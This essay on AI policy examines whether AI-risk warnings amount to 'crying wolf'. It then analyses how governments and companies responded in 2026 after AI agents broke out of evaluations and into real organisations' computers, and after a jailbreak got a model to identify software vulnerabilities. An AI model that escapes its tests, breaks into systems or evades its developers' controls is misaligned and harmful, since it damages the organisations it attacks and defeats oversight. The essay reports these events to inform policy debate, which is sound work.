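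The reasons people gave for their opposition also have little to do with rogue agents. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. The most common reason was the environment (28%), followed by noise and other nuisances (15%), a general distrust of AI and its makers (13%), and utility bills (10%). Opposition is somewhat connected to wider views of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them.

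Vivid evidence does seem to have influenced these votes, but that evidence was a large building on the edge of town, not a break-in at a company most voters had never heard of. An official who wanted to please this electorate would restrict building permits. Two thirds of adults in the ABC poll said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, so an official who also wanted to regulate the models would have public support, though she would probably not lose many votes by leaving them alone.

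### The model that OpenAI held back

People who think AI experts cry wolf usually cite GPT-2 first, a program OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had learned to predict the next word from about eight million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

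OpenAI said it withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019 because it was concerned that people could use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It called withholding the model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. Journalists shortened this to "too dangerous to release", and many readers now remember a warning about misuse as a prediction of doom.

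The company released larger versions in May and August. In August, two graduate students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy and said anyone could reproduce it for about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November and said that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the August version 6.72, so OpenAI had been withholding very little since August.

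No wave of fake news followed GPT-2's release. This is better evidence of a false alarm than the quiet start of 2000, when programmers had already repaired the systems that might have failed. Anyone could download GPT-2 for free, so if it had been very dangerous, somebody would probably have shown it. The warning was wrong about GPT-2 but less clearly wrong about the technology, because by 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had found more than 1,000 unreliable sites written largely by much stronger models.

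OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model seems close to proportionate to a moderate chance of a moderate harm. Researchers went without the full model for nine months, but the decision was easy to reverse, and OpenAI set a date for reconsidering it, which the officials behind the swine flu campaign never did. The greater damage was to the credibility of later warnings, and OpenAI could have reduced it by quantifying the risk.

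### Seven years of warnings

GPT-2 alone would be weak evidence for the charge, but critics can also point to later warnings. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and nobody stopped. Later that year, The Future Society, a non-profit group, proposed strict duties for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Developers would have had to withdraw any they couldn't show to be trustworthy. Meta had already put Llama 2, a model above that level, online for anyone to download. Hundreds of millions of people now use systems far beyond either limit, and no catastrophe has followed.

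Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, said at the paper's DealBook Summit in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world", and people were starting to discount their predictions. Serazio (2026) makes a similar point in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He describes a panic about a rogue model and a call for a moratorium before revealing that he is writing about the spring of 2023.

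Critics can make the charge of crying wolf even if nobody named a date, because people who demand an emergency halt imply that the emergency is near. If they repeat the demand for each new generation of models, they have been wrong about the timing each time. Listeners who judge them by this record, and by what they stand to gain, have some reason to be suspicious.

### What would count as a failed prediction

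The usual reply is that very few people predicted disaster from the models in question. The 2023 letter did not predict when a catastrophe would happen. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for foundational work on AI, said that year that machines might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043. Critics who accuse the field of failed prophecies usually quote proposals for rules rather than predictions, and a person can favour a precaution against a 5% risk without expecting the harm to happen.

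This reply works well for careful speakers but less well for campaigners who left out the 5%. Critics can also fairly fault The Future Society's limit, even though it was not a prediction. Strict duties for a model that thousands of people were already using without incident needed a better justification than they got.

Many warnings are also conditional, such as the warning that a system would be dangerous if it could outwit its developers. GPT-2 could not do this and often lost track of its own story within a page, so its harmlessness was not evidence against the warning. But a vague condition can let people postpone testing a warning forever. Speakers can avoid this by naming the ability that would make a system dangerous and the harm they would then expect.

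A forecast that gives a disaster a low probability is hard to refute, even if it sets a deadline. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade. Suppose an observer thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If humanity survives to 2036, the observer should still give the 10% figure a 47% chance of having been right. Nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction, so people can only look back on the ones that failed.

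Forecasts of smaller events are a better test of whether researchers have cried wolf. Researchers had warned for years that capable agents might get around their controls to finish a task, and in 2026 several did. These incidents make it odd to say that the warnings have never been right, though they don't prove that a larger danger exists.

### Whether fear sells AI

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who has long written about AI risk, describes several versions of the accusation that warnings are a form of marketing on his blog Astral Codex Ten. One holds that saying a product could kill everyone makes businesses think it is powerful enough to be useful at work. Another holds that talk of extinction distracts the press from plagiarism and water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which the warnings frighten politicians into writing rules that only the biggest companies can meet.

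Alexander answered in October 2026 that all of them are "clearly false". Many people who give the same warnings don't work for the companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Others risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI without signing a promise not to criticise it, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up more when he left Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

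The company heads were also worried before they had AI products to sell. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was debating the risk with other worried people in 2013, when he had no job in technology. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

These dates are strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are correct. Amodei's opponent in that 2013 debate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has done as much as anyone to spread the fear of AI. Many of the founders, the people who later resigned and the outside critics learned the argument in the same small circle, so their warnings are not independent evidence. Hinton, whom Alexander lists among the unaffiliated, worked at Google until 2023. A survey of researchers includes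 more people from outside that circle, although those already worried about the subject may be more likely to answer.

Serazio claims that the warnings help sell the product whether or not anyone intends it, so sincerity doesn't settle that claim either. He thinks the warnings can be both true and good advertising for companies preparing to sell shares to the public. This may hold for investors, but it fits the general public badly. In the ABC poll, more people saw a high risk of extinction from AI (33%) than a big chance that it would make people more productive (20%).

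An essay in Prospect, a British magazine, argues that concern about future AI distracts from the harms of current AI. Its author complains that journalists treat AI developers as the only experts, and quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave today's technology ungoverned. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried about both kinds of harm, which is evidence against such distraction among the public. But the experiments tested responses to headlines, so they can't show how legislators divide their limited time.

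### Distrusting the company and believing the danger

Americans distrust the people who issue many of the warnings. In a July 2026 Gallup survey cited by Dossier's *The Midterms and AI's Credibility Problem*, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The article blames Amodei and other executives for describing their product on television as a possible catastrophe and then going back to building it. In the 2023 poll that Axios published, 82% already said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI.

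In the fable, the villagers don't believe there is a wolf because they distrust the boy. Distrust of AI companies may instead make people more worried about AI, because the companies giving the warnings also control the technology. Someone who thinks a developer is dishonest or greedy can decide that its warnings are hype, or that it can't be trusted to control something dangerous. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. People who thought the harm was invented would be unlikely to have that worry.

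Many people must hold both attitudes. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans are concerned about a threat to human survival from AI, and Gallup's figure implies that 73% don't trust businesses with AI. If both figures are right, at least 46% are both concerned and distrustful. The polls took place two months apart and neither is exact, but the overlap is too large to be explained by sampling error. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which makes sense for people who worry about the danger and distrust the companies.

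The polls up to November 2026 give little support to Roose's fear that people are discounting the predictions, and not much more to the idea that the incidents caused a panic. But the polls don't measure how people respond to warnings. Voters could keep telling pollsters they are worried while giving less attention to each new warning, and officials who hear such warnings every week could tire of them much sooner.

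The warnings of 2026 may also be riskier for the people who make them, because some include a date. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, his critics will have the dated quotation they have lacked, and few of them will mention that it described only a possibility.

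## What governments and AI companies did after the incidents of 2026

The year 2026 was a rough natural test of whether vivid failures drive policy. AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations, the agents' makers admitted it, and legislators already had ideas for bills. If demonstrated failures push policy toward alarm, strict and binding rules should have followed quickly. But the test has no control group. Within four months of the first disclosure, a researcher publicly resigned, company heads called for a slowdown and a national election took place, and any of these could have changed policy.

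### A breach in July and the steps around it

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The breach began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced cyberattacks. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models at the end of July and a fourth in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes further disclosures that month by several companies, including Google. OpenAI's agents had probed US and Australian government websites. Some breaches had gone unnoticed for months.

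| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US government restricts access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding order, in force until 30 June |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic announce pauses in some training | Voluntary |
| 9 September | California's governor signs two laws on AI auditing | Binding state law |
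| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise access to outside evaluators | Voluntary |
| 16 September | One senator blocks a kill-switch bill | Proposal |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Voluntary |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign a safety accord | Voluntary |
| 19 November | A House Democrat outlines a rewritten FRONTIER Act | Proposal |

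The one binding federal step in the table came before OpenAI's disclosure and had nothing to do with the break-ins.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier AI model.

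The government acted on test evidence. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day as the directive, objected that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

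Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but others agreed. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* notes that the capabilities in Amazon's report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge, and dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". If every model can do something, Fable's ability to do it is not evidence that Fable is more dangerous than the rest. Withdrawing Fable also left attackers free to use the other models.

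Officials' better argument was their fear that the small jailbreak meant larger ones would soon follow and expose the full abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had described as dangerous in the wrong hands. But Anthropic had said at the launch that narrow jailbreaks were inevitable, and that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal one, which would unlock a wide range of abilities. Amazon's finding was therefore likely whether the safeguards were strong or weak. A suspension of a few days while government experts checked the comparison with other models would have been easy to defend, but on the public evidence, the eighteen-day suspension looks like an alarmed reaction.

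The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* relays a claim that officials thought a group linked to China might have gained access to Mythos. The claim is second-hand and short on detail, but it would explain why the government barred foreigners, since that would not stop an American hacker from using the same jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, suspected another motive, telling CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". Hostility probably isn't the whole explanation, because NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a similar government request, although Anthropic was given an order.

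The government lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests, which makes the model less useful for the sake of closing a gap that hardly mattered. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic wanted Congress to let the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts.

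### Kill switches for models on sale

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill included revenue thresholds and a scale of fines, so they had probably done much of the work already. The idea was also older, since California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, had included a similar requirement. The breach therefore influenced when the sponsors introduced the bill more than what it proposed.

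Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for a company that defied an emergency order.

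The act might not have applied to the breach at Hugging Face. It covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour), and the breach began inside a structured test. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model. It also applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which could exempt even a released model for its first year, depending on how regulators define a system.

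A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers, but this would not get around the other two conditions. The exclusion for testing does have a purpose, since testers provoke dangerous behaviour every day and might well run fewer tests if they had to report each staged failure. Limiting it to tests that affect nobody outside the company would serve the same purpose without exempting a break-in like this one.

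In the Senate, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy proposed a similar bill, which he described as a requirement for anyone who wants to "sell an advanced AI model" in the United States. That bill, too, would seem not to cover unreleased models. On 16 September he asked to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the subject, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Paul's worry is reasonable for an open-ended rule, but a cost threshold like Lieu's, which starts at $100 million of computing for training, would exempt most small medical programs.

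A kill switch also helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI did, so OpenAI first needed a way to notice what its agents were doing. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members from New Jersey and New York announced on 9 September, comes closer to meeting that need. It would have the government's standards institute develop ways to track agents and monitor their actions, though only as guidelines.

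The FRONTIER Act fits the breach better than either kill-switch bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would require audits that vary with a developer's revenue and resources, and create a senior post to license the auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work as well as its sales, but only if the work posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The act grew out of a June draft, so the breach did not inspire it. It also includes a large concession to developers, since it would stop states from adding new rules on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports.

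Some proposals went well beyond what the summer's incidents had shown. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans to permanently ban superintelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The break-ins showed that leading companies could not reliably contain their agents, which is a good argument for better containment and perhaps for a temporary halt. The case for a permanent ban depends much more on prior beliefs about superintelligence. But sponsors risk little with a bill that never comes to a vote, and counting such bills as policy would make Congress look far more alarmed than it was.

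### A resignation and a Senate bill

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward self-improving AI. His post offered his judgement rather than new test results, but he gave up a lot of money to publish it, which made it more credible.

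Coxon's resignation seems to have stirred Congress more than the breach seven weeks earlier. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote on 10 September that the warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and the majority leader John Thune, were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that they might introduce the following week. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, citing Gold's report, says the resignation largely motivated the bill. Gold's article doesn't make that claim. It calls the bill "in-the-works", and WLRN lists it as "revived", so the resignation probably sped up work that had already begun.

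The timing also makes Coxon's influence look greater than it was. Congress was away for much of the time between the breach and his resignation, and was about to return when he resigned. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* cites both the hacking incidents and the departing researchers as reasons for the pressure.

The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. Negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of the precautions and send in government auditors. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of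 the same risks.

Nineteen days after Gold's report, the talks had stopped. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked an AI safety bill from Warner, while two of his other bills, on hospital cybersecurity and the tax service, passed the Senate. A single objection can stop a bill even in the weeks when attention is highest, so the block doesn't show how the other 99 senators would have voted.

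### The accord of 29 September

Before the talks failed, Trump had called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He made the remark on 14 September, a day when AI stocks fell around the world, and also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. Reuters took his remarks to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

Yet fifteen days later he signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Unlike the kill-switch bills, these promises could in principle cover a company's internal tests as well as its products. But they are voluntary, so a company that breaks them faces little more than embarrassment.

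The accord suited what Trump already wanted. Ten days earlier he had promised not to hold the industry back, and self-policing is the lightest form of oversight available. Still, a president who believed the whole subject was a hoax and felt no pressure could have done nothing. The incidents, the polls and the company heads' own warnings seem to have been enough to make him hold a ceremony, though they did not lead to a law.

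Advocacy groups wanted much more. In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies argued that the incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts together "demand a strong response". They asked for standards that the government would set and enforce, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further. They also wanted the audits to cover models that companies use only internally, which would have closed the gap in the kill-switch bills.

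The federal government's best defence is that hacking was already illegal and that the companies had disclosed these breaches without any new law. That is a fair reason to hesitate over licences and bans, but not to forgo a duty to report, because voluntary disclosure covers only what a company chooses to admit. A *New York Times* article published on the day of the accord reported that OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly, but that executives dismissed the warnings rather than delay releases. The federal response after July was complacent, because a duty to report imposes little burden and needs little proof of danger to justify it.

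It was also much weaker than the response in June, even though the evidence was stronger. In June, the administration had withdrawn a model from every user because of a demonstration that Claude Haiku could repeat. Later, it accepted promises after agents had attacked real companies and probed the administration's own websites. Part of the reason is that an export order needs no vote and affects a single company, whereas a safety law would bind the whole industry and perhaps frighten investors. Both decisions would have been easier to predict from Trump's support for the industry's growth and his view of AI as largely a contest with China than from the evidence alone.

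### State laws, and two responses abroad

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The first requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the second creates a register of AI auditors. LaCasse gives the deadlines as January 2028 and January 2029, which are too far off to suggest panic.

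The breach does not seem to have produced the laws. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025 and had to pass them by the end of August, before Coxon resigned. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted what developers could do, and in 2026 he signed two that help outsiders check developers' work. A consistent preference for lighter rules would explain both decisions without the break-ins. The summer's news may have made signing easier, but nothing in the laws clearly resulted from it. As LaCasse describes it, SB 813 also concerns models on the market, so like the kill-switch bills it would not cover models that have not been released.

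Illinois passed its legislation before OpenAI's disclosure, so the breach could not have caused it. Florida instead asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. If a judge granted that order, it would be far harsher than anything in California's laws.

In the European Union, a law postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. EU governments had settled the delay before they knew of the breach, so it cannot have been a reaction to it. The delay is also weak evidence of complacency about rogue agents, because the postponed rules mainly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. Australia responded with an inquiry, which does not yet commit the government to anything but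 may establish what happened before anyone writes new rules.

### The companies stop and start

In February, before any of these incidents, Anthropic had loosened its best-known promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It now said that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August it nonetheless said that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A failure publicly attributed to the company was a better guide to what it would do than its written pledge.

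OpenAI did more. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and on 25 September it stopped training its most capable models. Three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. A company whose agents keep getting out of its tests has good reason to stop testing and training such agents until it can contain them. The second pause suggests the first had not fixed the problem. OpenAI set its own conditions for starting again, so outsiders could not tell whether either pause was long enough, but the pauses are hard to call excessive. By December OpenAI had already reported test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

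These decisions cost money, which makes them the best evidence from 2026 that failures can change behaviour, but they may have had other causes. By the end of September OpenAI faced Florida's lawsuit and an investigation by the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, whose Senate subcommittee had sent it 16 questions about the breach. A voluntary pause is cheaper than a compulsory one, and it looks good at a hearing. But OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national rules on 9 September, when it could have stayed quiet. It may have hoped to shape those rules, but it also cited the capabilities of its own models, a problem few companies would volunteer.

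In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise that day. Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis praised the essay but made no similar commitments. According to Lau and colleagues, four paying customers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that a joint slowdown broke antitrust law. Hawley opposed giving the companies an exemption. Rivals therefore faced legal risk if they slowed down together, and a company that slowed down alone risked losing business to the others.

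### Congress after the midterms

The November election changed who would write any federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Democrats also disagree with each other over licensing, liability and taxes, according to National Law Review, which expects hearings and demands for documents to come before laws.

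Some of that had begun by December. House Democrats who lead committees had asked five developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. That is much faster than the 15 days in Lieu's bill, but it is only a request, and a company can't report an incident until it notices it. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus that plans, among other things, to work out the causes of AI failures quickly and brief Congress on them. If the caucus had existed in July, it could have told Lieu and Moran that the breach came from a test of an unreleased model.

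Lieu, now chair of the House Democratic caucus, still hoped to pass his bill before the old Congress ended on 3 January. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, require more incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no consensus about what a final law should contain, or whether it should override state laws at all.

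Washington acted fast on a different scandal that autumn. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of a large Nvidia customer, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. By 16 November the Commerce Department had issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. A week later it put the customer and six other companies on a trade blacklist, and leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip controls to the annual defence bill. Officials had investigated the customer well before the story, so the news was not the only cause. Acting was also easier than it was on rogue agents, because the government already had the legal powers and almost nobody in Congress wanted to be seen helping China.

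A federal law could still pass after five months without one. The theory of punctuated equilibrium predicts a long stalemate followed by a sudden, large change. Attention had also lasted longer than expected if people simply get bored, although the election and the Nvidia scandal kept renewing it.

### Can anyone refuse a warning shot?

People who want stricter rules for AI have argued for years about whether warning shots, failures that frighten governments without doing lasting damage, will help their case. Many expect officials to ignore arguments until an accident makes the danger real to them. Others think an event becomes a warning only when somebody interprets it as one. Because a warning shot does little harm, a doubter can call it a bug that engineers have since fixed, or even take it as proof that the system can cope. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people similarly gave spacecraft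 managers credit when a mission escaped failure by luck.

The second group can point to 2026, when people interpreted the same events differently and most kept the remedies they had already favoured. ARI and its allies thought the break-ins showed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Paul saw a reason for more study and Lieu saw a reason for a kill switch, while some critics saw only a badly built test environment. Trump kept calling the larger danger a hoax.

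But hardly anyone denied that the agents had broken in, so the argument moved from whether AI systems would do such things to who should answer for them. Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity. He still planned a bill to make companies liable for damage by agents they had designed recklessly, and users liable for deploying them recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A senator can support that without deciding whether the breach was a warning of anything worse. As Hawley described it, liability would depend on recklessness and damage, so the bill might also cover a breach that began in a test. But it would apply only after the damage, so it would not help against the catastrophe that ARI fears.

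The incidents affected the timing of policy more than its content. Lieu and Moran acted within two days, and both parties produced bills at a rate that is hard to explain without the break-ins. The content came largely from existing drafts and ideas. People who want a particular rule therefore have reason to write it before the next accident, and to check it against the accident before they introduce it. The kill-switch bills were introduced without that check.

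Another argument is that governments don't need an accident to act on AI, because it could threaten the people in power as well as everyone else. Governments treated nuclear weapons as urgent before anyone had detonated one, but they responded by building the bomb, which makes the precedent less reassuring. The order against Fable 5 is a closer example of a government acting before any harm, though it was based on a test that showed very little.

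If accidents do drive policy, one worse than the breach at Hugging Face should lead Congress to pass the binding federal law it did not pass in 2026. National Law Review seems to expect this too. After the midterms, it advised companies that comprehensive legislation might stay out of reach "absent a major AI incident". AI agents had by then broken into several organisations and probed government websites, but National Law Review evidently did not consider those incidents major.

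## How clean and null AI results have been used in decisions

The break-ins of 2026 were visible failures, but governments and companies also make decisions when they have seen no failures, and they often cite that absence as a reason. The reassuring evidence may have caused the decision, or it may only have justified one they would have made anyway. Nobody can directly observe what they would have decided if the evidence had been worse, but people who are really waiting for evidence can usually say what would be enough, and they change course when they get it.

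### California waits for evidence

SB 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that California might have to act without the federal government, but said that any such action must be based on empirical evidence. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed in the previous 30 days, which dealt with "specific, known risks".

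Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that developers must adopt safety protocols. But he thought the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He did not say what such a study would have to find before he would sign a similar bill.

Newsom's other objections had little to do with missing evidence. The bill selected models by their cost and computing power, so it would have ignored small specialised models while imposing strict standards on harmless uses of large ones. Newsom warned that the small models might be just as dangerous, in which case the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He may have been right, but he too was predicting a harm nobody had yet seen.

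The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought Newsom's veto message contradicted itself. In his summary, the bill mainly required anyone spending $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol of their own choosing, and Newsom had just said that safety protocols must be adopted. The summary leaves out the parts companies disliked most, including the shutdown requirement and the state's power to sue. Newsom could have wanted protocols and still thought those parts needed stronger evidence.

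In a letter quoted by Casper and colleagues, members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Newsom there was "little scientific evidence of harm" from advanced models, meaning catastrophic harm. This was true, but it would also have been true if much more dangerous models were two years away. The lack of past catastrophes therefore provided almost no evidence about how dangerous later models would be.

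When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li and other experts would help the state produce the missing analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their report of June 2025 favoured public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A critic might have expected them to recommend delay, because Li had co-founded an AI company and, in the paper she wrote with Bommasani and others, had asked for a high standard of evidence.

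On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which did much of this. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and annual outside audits. The auditing laws he signed in September 2026 added some outside checks.

SB 53 also selects models by computing power, which Newsom had called a flaw in the earlier bill. No AI catastrophe had happened between the two bills. Tests such as the blackmail experiments had produced some new evidence, but the bill had changed much more than the evidence had. The lack of evidence therefore seems to have mattered less to Newsom than how much the bill demanded of companies. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

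He has been more willing to restrict what people do with AI when the possible victims are easy to picture. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 he signed limits on addictive features for children and a ban on employers leaving firing decisions to AI alone. This fits his stated preference for known risks, so his appeal to evidence was probably sincere as well as convenient. But it was a poor reason for a one-year delay to the duties to publish and report, which would have helped produce the evidence he wanted.

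### Four finishers against five

The California dispute was about evidence that nobody had yet collected. The largest trial of whether AI helps beginners do potentially dangerous laboratory work produced a null result, meaning that researchers found no statistically significant effect. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

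For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

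The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help amateurs, although these figures are easy to report as proof of that. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI doubled the odds of success. It would therefore find no significant difference about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI made no difference. Someone who initially thought those two possibilities equally likely, and learned only that the difference was not significant, should lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

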